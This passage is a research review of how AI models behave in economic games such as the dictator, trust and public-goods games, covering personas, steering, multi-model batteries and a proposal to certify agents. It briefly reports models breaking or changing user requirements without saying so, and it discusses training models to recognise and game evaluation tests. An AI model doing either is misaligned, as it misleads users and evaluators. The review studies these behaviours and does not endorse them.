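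Cook and colleagues also estimated the models' inequality aversion with a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula that allows for random error. For eight of the nine models with estimates, the guilt parameter was between about 1.5 and 3.7. The human averages they cite are between 0.4 and 0.5 for both guilt and envy. A model that usually splits evenly must have a guilt parameter above 0.5, so we can be more confident that the models exceed the human average than about how far they exceed it.

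The choices don't determine the guilt and envy parameters exactly, because the amount of random error is also unknown. Phi 4's estimated guilt parameter is 1.48 and its envy parameter is 1.82, but values of 0.99 and 0.66 with half the error would predict the same choices. A guilt parameter above 1 implies that the model would destroy its own money just to reduce its lead over someone else. An ordinary dictator game doesn't let it do this, but a researcher could easily test the prediction.

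Cook and colleagues disguised the game to see whether the even splits depended on the models recognising a sharing problem. In one version, a currency trader could sell a position to an institution at a discount or close it at the full market price. The payoffs had the same structure, with the discount in place of the gift. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and other models also moved towards self-interest as the disguise became more abstract or the other party more anonymous.

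This result is not strong evidence against a general aversion to inequality, because the disguise is not neutral. Few people think a trader should hand half the value of a position to a bank, and someone who shares a windfall with a stranger may bargain hard at work without being inconsistent. The result does rule out the simpler claim that these models prefer equal payoffs whatever the money is for. A company that wants to know how its purchasing agent will treat suppliers can therefore learn little from an ordinary dictator game.

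### Assigning a persona

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) contains two system prompts for the dictator game that are identical except that one calls the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one. A model that gives more under the "generous" prompt is following the instruction, so the result doesn't show what it would do without that instruction.

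An early experiment with trust games shows how much such an instruction can change the result. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Each chatbot played with no persona, with a selfish one and with an unselfish one. The table gives the average share of the endowment sent in a one-shot game.

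| Chatbot | Selfish persona | Unselfish persona |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% |

Without a persona, all three chatbots sent roughly half. Across all the games, changing the persona affected the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the chatbot. All three chatbots are long obsolete, so these figures are only of historical interest, but personas still make results hard to interpret. If one developer tests a model with a selfish persona and another tests a different model with an unselfish one, the comparison will mostly reflect the personas.

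The personas also exaggerated human differences. Ou and colleagues compared the selfish personas with people who had given less than 10% in a dictator game. Those people still sent about half of their money in the trust game, so ChatGPT-4 and Claude were much more selfish than the people they were meant to resemble. The chatbots seem to have applied the everyday meaning of "selfish" to every decision, whereas someone who gives nothing in a dictator game may still send money in a trust game in the hope of a return.

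A persona that doesn't mention the trait usually has much less effect. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional biographies, with details such as age, occupation and home town, and collected about 25,000 dictator decisions from each model. Differences between the biographies explained only 1% to 6% of the variation in offers for six of the models. In the role of an accountant called Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% but cited her professional experience as the reason, so the persona changed the explanation more than the choice.

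Gemma 3 was the exception. It gave nothing without a persona but gave something under many of the biographies, which explained 65% of the variation in its offers. Moving the same biography between the system prompt and the user's message also changed its offers by about 18 percentage points, compared with 3 points or less for the other models. That is a substantial shift for a change that is close to neutral, since the biography's content is the same in either position. Anyone reporting a generosity score for Gemma 3 would have to specify both the persona and its position in the prompt.

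In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) gave GPT-4o and models from four open-weight families personas that randomly combined demographic details with Myers-Briggs personality types. The effects followed no general pattern. For example, giving the persona a higher household income made Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models more generous but Phi 3 and Qwen 2.5 models less generous. GPT-4o did not respond significantly to any of the personality dimensions.

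Ma counts a model as successful when its personas differ in the same ways real people do. That is the right test for a simulated survey, but it can mislead as a test of the model's own disposition. If GPT-4o gives the same amount whether the prompt describes an extravert or an introvert, it fails as a simulation, but its behaviour stays consistent when the prompt changes details that needn't affect the decision.

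### Changing a model's internal activity

A researcher with access to a model's weights can change its behaviour without changing the prompt. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues, with instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. They subtracted the average activations of the selfish responses from those of the altruistic ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activations. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model plays a game is called steering.

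Without steering, the model gave an average of $15 out of $100 in the dictator game. With three times the altruism direction added, it gave up to $55. It also offered more in the ultimatum game and paid more to someone it had previously harmed. The researchers derived the direction from moral dilemmas, not games, so these results suggest that decisions in different games partly depend on something shared inside the model. This is some evidence for a general tendency, but it comes from one small model.

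Subtracting the direction did not reliably make the model selfish. Subtracting a moderate amount reduced giving slightly, but subtracting a larger amount raised offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games. Altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model, in which case a single generosity score would misdescribe them. However, the larger subtraction also made the responses less coherent, which could explain the higher offers equally well.

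Steering sometimes affected what the model wrote more than what it did. In the game about compensating a victim, the strongest altruism steering tripled another model's ratings of how altruistic the responses sounded, but raised the payment by only half. In trust games, steering towards forgiveness made the responses sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it. A profile based on explanations could therefore rank models differently from one based on choices.

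Cook and colleagues obtained a similar direction by contrasting a "rationally optimizing" agent with a "fair and equitable" one in prompts about the currency trader. Adding it moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an even split. Subtracting it at extreme strengths could make even Gemma 3 share.

Such experiments show that the same weights can produce both generous and selfish choices, depending partly on the state that a prompt or an intervention puts the model in. This is evidence against treating generosity as a fixed property of the weights. It doesn't show that the model lacks a disposition, just as a drug that made people generous wouldn't show that they had no settled habits before taking it.

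### When a pattern counts as a disposition

Any set of results can be called a pattern after the fact, so a pattern is useful only if it predicts new results. Suppose a model gives 50% to a friend, 40% to a stranger it will meet later and 20% to a stranger it will never meet. If it gives 45%, 35% and 15% under a second wording, it has become slightly less generous, but the differences between recipients are the same. If it instead gives 20%, 45% and 30%, the first set of answers did not predict the second.

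Ma's experiments provide some evidence of regular patterns. Most models gave more to a friend than to a stranger, and eight out of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards. Allowing the dictator to take money as well as give it made most models less generous, as it did the people in List's experiment. Changing the stakes had mixed effects, so Ma's conclusion that the models responded inconsistently to such changes fits the stakes better than the recipient or the option to take.

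Ma compared only the trials in which a model calculated both players' payoffs correctly. That left 96% of the trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, so Qwen's remaining answers may not be typical. The friend condition also changes two things at once, because the dictator cares about the friend and the friend will know what the dictator did.

Ou and colleagues looked for a pattern in how players react to a partner. Human senders who received a larger share back sent more in the next round. This reaction was almost equally strong in selfish and unselfish people, even though the two groups sent different amounts. The chatbots showed no such regularity. Several of their reactions were positive in one version of the repeated game and negative in a nearly identical version that could end early.

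The procedure may have contributed to this apparent evidence against a stable pattern. Each chatbot played both sides against itself, and a single request covered five repeated games. In effect, the model wrote out a series of exchanges without a separate partner who could make unexpected decisions. A fairer test would send each of the partner's moves to the model separately and vary them independently of the model's own moves.

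The clearest evidence that context systematically changes models' choices comes from outside games. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of countries or outcomes from five models. Some prompts asked only for the choice, while others made it part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. These tasks changed the models' preferences much more than paraphrasing or random sampling did. On average, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North higher when the prompt mentioned no task.

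This evidence partly supports both readings. Unstable noise wouldn't move five models in the same direction, so their responses to context are at least partly regular. But their trade-offs between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region were worth one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. In a social-preference game, a comparable change in the weight an agent places on other people's money, from 0.2 to 0.5, could turn it from a free rider into a full contributor to a public good.

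The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using a prompt without a task as the neutral baseline. In the country rankings, such prompts produced answers towards one end of each model's range. An ordinary dictator prompt may be just as unrepresentative. Averaging the results of ten paraphrases would not correct this, because all ten would still describe a game between two players with money to divide.

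## Batteries of games given to many models

Batteries that give many models the same games under the same prompts let a company choosing between two models compare how they play. They also let it check whether the model that shares more in one game shares more in the others, at least for the wording used. Researchers have run such batteries since 2024, and the largest discussed here covers 25 models.

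### From ChatGPT to several developers

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of ChatGPT with people in a series of economic games. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to models from five developers, using 50 answers from each model in each game.

Each round of this version of the Turing test compared one choice by a model with one by a person, both picked at random. The model won if its choice was the more common one among people. Llama 3.1 405B won 46.4% of its rounds, whereas one randomly picked person beat another in only 39.5%, with the remaining rounds tied or lost. A model can therefore look more human than people do by always giving a popular answer, which makes the test a poor guide to its disposition.

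The choices themselves are more useful. Most of the five main models gave away half of the money in the dictator game, and four of the five cooperated in at least 94% of prisoner's dilemmas. Yet most contributed only half of their money in the public-goods game, which poses a similar problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered at least $90 out of $100 in the ultimatum game but cooperated less than the other four in the prisoner's dilemma.

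In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models make five decisions: how much to give as a dictator, how much to offer and how much to accept in the ultimatum game, how much to contribute to a public good, and how much risk to take in a gamble. A small Qwen 2.5 model gave more than people did in the dictator and ultimatum games but contributed less to the public good. GPT-4o gave exactly half as a dictator in all 100 runs, and as a responder it was always willing to accept $1 out of $100.

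Wang and colleagues then had models choose from a list of 21 amounts instead of naming any amount, and 11 of the 20 average scores changed significantly. A battery that uses lists in some games and free answers in others could therefore produce differences between games that come from the answer format rather than the model's preferences. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation, also changed about 36% of the scores tested.

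### Twenty-five models in thirty-eight games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The experiment had 51,906 trials, most of which were ten rounds of one game with one opponent. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public-goods games and three related problems, such as how much to take from a shared resource.

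Across those ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but that ratio is unstable because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have halved.

The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. In coordination games, where both players usually gain by making matching choices, scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores for strategic depth, based on games such as the beauty contest, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. The standard deviation was 6% of the average for coordination and 11% for strategic depth, compared with about 52% for cooperation, calculated from the published rates.

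Affonso concludes that the models share strategic competence but differ in their willingness to cooperate. The contrast is large, although the choice of games may exaggerate it. For example, the coordination category includes matching pennies, in which two skilled players match only half the time, so including it makes good players' scores more similar.

The table shows how seven of the models behaved in the cooperation games.

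| Model | All rounds | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
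| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Affonso compares the models' rates with an average of 37% for people in the prisoner's dilemma. That figure comes from one-shot games, so it is not a good benchmark for ten rounds with the same opponent.

### Different models, different opponents

The models at the two ends of the range played different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials planned for each combination of game and opponent. Fixed strategies are simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The nine frontier models, which were larger and more expensive, played only the fixed strategies, once each.

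Most of the models react strongly to their opponents, so a model's cooperation rate depends partly on which opponents it meets. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after an opponent had cooperated and 5.1% after one had defected. If Haiku had kept those two rates but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, its overall cooperation rate would have risen from 39.8% to about 52%. That would close about 40% of the gap between the two models. Affonso suggests that the gap may come from the larger models' greater capability.

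This correction is probably too large. Opponents like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a cooperative model, so Opus partly caused its opponents' behaviour. The correction also barely changes the result for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after an opponent had cooperated. The gap between the two ends of the range therefore reflects a real difference in how the models played, but its exact size is uncertain.

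Comparisons within each group are safer. Among the nine frontier models, all four Claude models cooperated more than any model from OpenAI or Google. But among the other sixteen, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than Gemini 3 Flash (56.8%), GPT-4o Mini (50.3%) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (49.4%). Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the sixteen models had between 1,529 and 4,532 recorded trials each, and some may have met certain opponents more often than others did.

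These mixed results weaken Affonso's claim that a model's developer is the best predictor of its cooperation. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation in the 25 published cooperation rates. But randomly assigning the same seven developer names to the models would account for 25% on average, because there are so many names for so few models.

The ranking also depends on one basic wording of each game. Affonso randomised the options' letters and order, which guards against the label preferences found in other studies. He also planned to vary the cover stories, goals and personality prompts but did not run those versions at scale.

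### Reactions to opponents and the last round

Every prompt stated how many rounds the game would last, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Affonso suggests that the Gemini 3 models build a reputation and exploit it at the end, whereas the most cooperative Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake.

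Claude's behaviour also fits a simpler rule much like tit-for-tat, which ignores how many rounds remain. Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after an opponent had cooperated, but did so only 4.5% of the time after a defection. A player who valued cooperation for its own sake would presumably cooperate with defectors more often than that. If 60% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6's usual reactions would lead it to cooperate about 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

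Affonso also calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they cooperated in fewer than 3% of rounds after a defection, and compares them to players who never forgive. But a strict tit-for-tat player would score 0% on this measure and still resume cooperating as soon as the opponent did. To identify a grudge, one has to look at how a model responds when an opponent defects and then cooperates again. GPT-4.1 also meets the numerical definition, at 1.5%, yet Affonso places it in a different category.

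Unlike most models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2% of the time) than after cooperation (14.3%). Affonso can't tell whether this reflects contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training. The result is also hard to reconcile with the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where the same model contributed nearly all its tokens. Their game allowed rewards and punishments, so how much Llama cooperates may depend heavily on the kind of dilemma.

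### Twelve small models and human averages

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how closely twelve open-weight models match people. All twelve are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. He ran them in August 2026, having decided in advance how close to the human average a result had to be to count as a match.

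| Measure | Human average | Allowed difference | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods contribution, first round | 50% | 10 points | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contribution, last round | 15% | 10 points | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 5 points | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 5 points | 0 of 12 |

The eight matches in the first row are weak evidence that these models share people's motives. The human average is about half, which is also an obvious choice for a model with no reason to prefer another amount. Two of the eight contributed half in nearly every run. Seven of the eleven models raised their contributions as the game went on, whereas people usually lower theirs.

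In most studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time on average. Two of the twelve models cooperated 7% of the time or less, and the other ten cooperated at least 73% of the time.

Bin Tareaf also checked how much these results depended on the set-up. Changing the presentation but not the information had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of the effects were large. Reversing the order of the two options reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changing the content, such as by adding a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

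### Change between versions

A profile may stop being accurate when a developer replaces the model. Affonso's results include several pairs and series of related models. Each row of the table compares models that played under the same design.

| Series | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
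| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 69.0%, 4.6 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation fell sharply in newer versions of OpenAI's small models and rose sharply in newer versions of Google's Flash models. Defection rose from about 50% of choices in GPT-4o Mini to 94% in GPT-5 Mini, so a company that upgraded from one to the other could get a much less cooperative agent. Neither trend holds for the developers' larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less often than Gemini 3 Pro. Each of these rates comes from 90 trials or fewer, but the 95% intervals within each pair do not overlap.

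Reasoning might explain some changes between versions, since it affected cooperation in other experiments. Affonso's results give limited support to that idea, because extended reasoning changed cooperation by only half a point in Claude Haiku 4.5 and two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other developers' models changed too. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated 7% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B, its successor of the same size, always cooperated. In the later Qwen3 series, the 4-billion-parameter model never cooperated and the 8-billion-parameter model always did. Updates under one product name can also change behaviour. Xie and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4 varied its choices less in most games and was more cautious in a gamble.

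The two 2026 batteries are therefore an unreliable guide to later models. The newest models Affonso tested are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the four batteries covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

### Whether generous models are generous in every game

Affonso reports no correlations between games across models, in either the paper or its supplement. Without them, readers can't judge how consistently models rank from game to game or calculate how reliable an average over the ten cooperation games is. The full dataset is public, so other researchers could calculate the correlations. It also includes a game in which an observer can pay to punish a selfish dictator, so they could test whether sharing and punishing are as separate in models as they are in people.

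Affonso says that trust follows the same pattern as cooperation. The models with the lowest and highest trust scores, GPT-5 Nano (0.03) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.66), fit this claim. But across the averages for the seven developers, cooperation and trust correlate at only about 0.1. Without Meta, the correlation rises to about 0.8. Meta's average comes entirely from Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated in a fifth of rounds but had a trust score of 0.59. With only seven developers, one unusual model can hide a strong correlation or create one.

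Affonso reports no relation between how models bargain and how much they cooperate. His evidence includes the Nash demand game, in which two players each claim a share of a sum and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than the whole. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, apparently regardless of how cooperative they were. However, this comparison leaves out the four models that cooperated about 70% of the time, because they never played other models. Affonso also reports that Claude models demanded relatively little and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests there may be some relation.

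He also looked for broad dimensions in the models' behaviour. The first accounts for 24.8% of the variation and the second for 10.1%, and he links them to prosociality and strategic competence. But the analysis used measures such as how varied a model's choices were and how often it repeated its most common choice. A model that always cooperated and one that always defected would score the same on both.

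Bin Tareaf doesn't report correlations between games either, but we can calculate some from his table of averages. Across eleven models, first-round public-goods contributions correlate at −0.36 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and at −0.39 with ultimatum offers. Cooperation and ultimatum offers correlate at −0.21. These figures show none of the positive correlations usually found in people.

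They don't rule out such correlations, though. With eleven models, the 95% interval around −0.36 runs from −0.79 to 0.30. Much of the negative relation comes from Qwen3-4B, which defected in every prisoner's dilemma but contributed everything to the public good. Without it, the correlation is about 0.08. Seven of the eleven models are also related, as members of the Qwen family, which adds further uncertainty.

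The evidence that models rank similarly across games is therefore thin and mixed. Claude's frontier models combine high cooperation with high trust, but some models rank high in one game and low in another, so an overall score for cooperation or generosity would be misleading for those models.

### Whether one set of preferences fits several games

Xie and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model's parameters are consistent across games. They estimated how much weight each model gives its own payoff compared with its partner's. A weight of 1 means complete selfishness, and 0.5 means the two payoffs count equally. GPT-4o's estimated weight was 0.50 in the dictator game, 0.53 as a sender in the trust game and 1.00 as a proposer in the ultimatum game.

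The formula may explain why GPT-4o seems to become completely selfish when it faces a veto. A model that always splits evenly gets a weight of 0.5 in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the same split looks selfish because offering half is close to the most profitable strategy against human responders. A model that applies one simple rule in both games could therefore appear to have inconsistent preferences. The estimate for people also rose, from 0.52 to 1.00.

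The basic formula describes equal splits poorly even in the dictator game. The two payoffs always add up to $100, so the formula predicts that a player who weights them equally will be indifferent between all divisions and choose at random. Most of the models instead gave exactly $50 almost every time. A second version of the formula, in which extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, does predict an equal split.

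A better test uses estimates from one experiment to predict choices in another. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs. Its guilt parameter was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy parameter was 0.18, close to the human 0.16. They also estimated its "Kantian concern", which is how much it favours the action that would be best if everyone took it, and found it indistinguishable from zero.

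GPT-4o's choices in the battery run by Wang and colleagues fit the guilt parameter but not the envy parameter. The guilt parameter predicts that GPT-4o will give away half as a dictator, and it did so every time. An envy parameter of 0.18 predicts that a responder will reject any offer below about $13 out of $100, but GPT-4o was always willing to accept $1, which implies a parameter of about 0.01 or lower. However, the two experiments used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model.

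A deeper problem with treating GPT-4o's estimates as preferences is that, according to Chen and colleagues, its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. A formula can still summarise such choices, but a player who weighs payoffs should react to substantial changes in them.

Bin Tareaf tested this reaction directly with an ultimatum game in which rejecting an offer paid the responder 40 points instead of nothing. Responders received a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. A responder who cares only about money should reject offers below 40 and accept the rest. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, did this. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points when it could have had 40.

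Failing this test doesn't always mean that a model ignores payoffs. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a remembered human threshold of about a third. But if the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder who accepts 33 gives up 7 points so that the proposer can have 67. A responder who values each of the proposer's points at between 0.10 and 0.14 of its own would make the same choices as Qwen3-32B.

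The same weight predicts that the model will contribute nothing in Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, where contributing is worthwhile only if the weight is above 0.5. Qwen3-32B contributed 15% in the first round and nothing in the last, so the prediction is fairly good. The weight fits the prisoner's dilemma less well. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, the model still defected in 32% of final rounds. A habit of defecting at the end explains this more easily than a small concern for the other player does.

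Parameter consistency thus has slightly more support than rank-order consistency, but only for particular models and pairs of games. None of the four batteries was used to estimate a model's preferences in some games and then systematically predict its choices in the rest.

### A proposal to certify models with games

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use such batteries to decide whether an AI agent is ready for economic work. An independent evaluator would first choose games that resemble the agent's job, such as trust games for an agent that manages clients' money or repeated pricing games for one that sets prices. The evaluator would then estimate the agent's preferences, test whether they predict its behaviour in related simulations, and issue a certificate if the results were acceptable. Developers would not have to publish their models' weights or training data.

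If a certified agent later caused harm, courts would presume that its developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version of the scheme would require developers of high-impact systems to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand independent testing.

A certificate would cover a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools, field of work and range of decisions. If any of these changed, the certificate would lapse or the agent would need a new test. This narrow scope is one of the proposal's strengths, since game results can change greatly with the prompt or the model version. It also means that a general battery like Affonso's, which used no system prompt, could not certify a company's agent.

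The proposal also includes training. Chen and colleagues report that training GPT-4o on a few hundred examples, generated from a formula for a player with Kantian concerns, changed its estimated preferences. The trained model's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it made things up as often as before. These results suggest that training on games can affect other behaviour. They don't establish that an ordinary model's game scores predict its behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues regard such predictive power as a condition for using a profile in governance.

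Developers might also train a model to recognise the games and play them fairly. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues would keep the test payoffs and descriptions secret and look for agents that play fairly whatever the payoffs are. They would treat deliberately training a model to recognise the tests like using the devices some car makers installed to cheat emissions tests. However, GPT-4o's ordinary play is highly cooperative and largely insensitive to payoffs, so an auditor who saw the same pattern in another model would need further evidence before concluding that its developer had cheated.

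## Whether game results predict what AI agents do in other tasks

A direct test of external validity would score a group of agents on games, then use the scores to predict what the same agents do in other tasks. The agents might negotiate a purchase, share a limited resource, or discover that they have made a mistake the user hasn't noticed. Among people, the correlation between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory averages about 0.14. No study published by early October 2026 appears to have run the test on AI agents.

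Researchers who give these games to AI recognise that the results may not predict behaviour in other tasks. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines how people think a model should play the dictator and ultimatum games on their behalf, and lists external validity among its limitations. Some studies predict new choices, but only within a single game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) asked 20 models what share of the money a trust-game receiver would return. GPT-4.1's expectations about other receivers helped predict what it returned when it played that role itself. It is still unknown whether GPT-4.1 would repay a favour during ordinary work.

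### Lasting habits in ordinary work

Games can predict how agents behave in their work only if agents have stable habits there. Zhao and colleagues looked for such habits by collecting 345,667 recorded runs by 80 models for their paper *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. The runs covered 12 categories of task, such as software engineering, research and web use. The researchers discarded unsuitable runs and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task category and harness, which left 27,803 to analyse.

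The researchers described each run by 318 features. Of these, 211 concern actions, such as how often an agent plans or how likely it is to analyse a result after running a command, and 107 concern wording, such as the share of words that are negations. They then subtracted the typical effect of each task category and harness, so that a model wouldn't seem unusual merely because of the tasks or harnesses it was tested with.

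To count as a possible trait, a feature had to pass three screens:

- **Stability within a task.** The researchers split each model's runs in a task category into two random halves and correlated the two sets of averages. They adjusted the result with the Spearman-Brown formula, because half the runs give a noisier average than all of them, and required at least 0.7. A correlation of 0.54 between the halves is just enough. This left 179 features.
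- **Consistency across tasks.** A model that plans more than others when fixing software should also plan more when searching the web. For each pair of task categories, the researchers correlated the averages of the models they had observed in both. The average over all pairs had to reach 0.3, a level that correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed. This left 118 features.
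- **Separation of models.** A feature can be stable because every model behaves alike. The researchers therefore required differences between models to account for at least 10% of the variation between runs. This left 79 features.

About a third of the features that were stable within a task failed the screen for consistency across tasks, so a model's habit in one kind of task may not appear in another. The features that passed may still predict a single run poorly, since up to 90% of the variation can be between runs by the same model. But if a feature correlates at 0.3 between task categories, its average over all 12 categories has a reliability of 0.84.

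A factor analysis reduced the 79 features to six factors.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Addresses the reader with words such as "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with positive interjections |
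| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "all" and "never" |

None of these factors is altruism, fairness or trust. "Responsible" sounds closest, but it describes an agent's wording. An agent that writes "please" may still take advantage of a supplier's error. The lack of a social factor doesn't show that models lack social traits, because coding and research tasks give an agent little chance to treat anyone unfairly, and factor analysis can detect only patterns in the recorded features.

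The names "planful" and "deliberate" may also be inaccurate, because another model labelled the actions and its labels agreed only weakly with a person's. On the 56 steps that both labelled, agreement was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model found planning in 22 of these steps and the person in 11. If the labelling model makes the same mistakes every time, its labels can still show lasting differences between models, even if the names misdescribe those differences.

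Zhao and colleagues also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different task category each time. The two factors based on actions reappeared every time, but the absolutist factor changed considerably when software engineering was left out. This shows that the main factors don't depend on any single kind of task, but it doesn't measure how accurately a model's behaviour in 11 categories predicts its behaviour in the twelfth.

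*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) comes closer to that kind of prediction. The researchers had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, with another model playing the user, and classified every run on 23 habits, such as how the agent acknowledges its errors. They then built one profile of each model from a random tenth of the tasks and another from the rest. A model's first profile was most similar to its own second profile 80% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. When each profile used half of the tasks, the figure was 90%.

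Recognising a model is easier than predicting what it will do, because a few noticeable habits may identify it even if its other habits vary. But some of these habits matter to users. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the problem and offered an alternative. Qwen's and Google's models more often broke or changed a requirement without clearly saying so. The study included no games, so we can't tell whether models that give more in dictator games are also more open about such problems.

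Many of these habits were hard to change with a prompt. The researchers told two Gemma models to adopt behaviours they rarely showed, which raised the average frequency of those behaviours from 3% or 4% to 22% or 23%. The models readily used more decorative symbols but hardly changed how they cited sources. Training the smaller Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5 didn't bring its profile noticeably closer to Opus's either. Prompting a model to play a selfish or generous persona can change its gifts in a game much more, so those gifts may be a poor guide to habits that are hard to change with a prompt.

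### Asking models about themselves

Models often describe themselves inaccurately, although asking them what they are like would take less work than recording what they do. Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with models' self-reported Big Five scores and found an average absolute correlation of 0.11. Their significance tests imply a sample of about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated scores would give an average of about 0.10. Models that described themselves as more agreeable scored slightly lower on the "responsible" factor. In *AgentHabit*, models correctly identified their own most common behaviour for 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random guessing.

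Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, investigated why questionnaires seem more reliable than they are. They gave eight open-weight models two questionnaires about values and two about the Big Five. For 104 real requests for advice or help, they also calculated how likely each model was to produce each of five prewritten responses. Ratings by 681 people had already linked the responses to particular values and traits.

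The two values questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlations with the ranking based on response probabilities were only 0.31 and 0.28. For the Big Five, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at 0.26 and 0.11 with the response probabilities. Agreement between two questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that either describes a model's behaviour. These results don't show which profile is right, because the probabilities of prewritten responses are an indirect measure of what a model would write freely.

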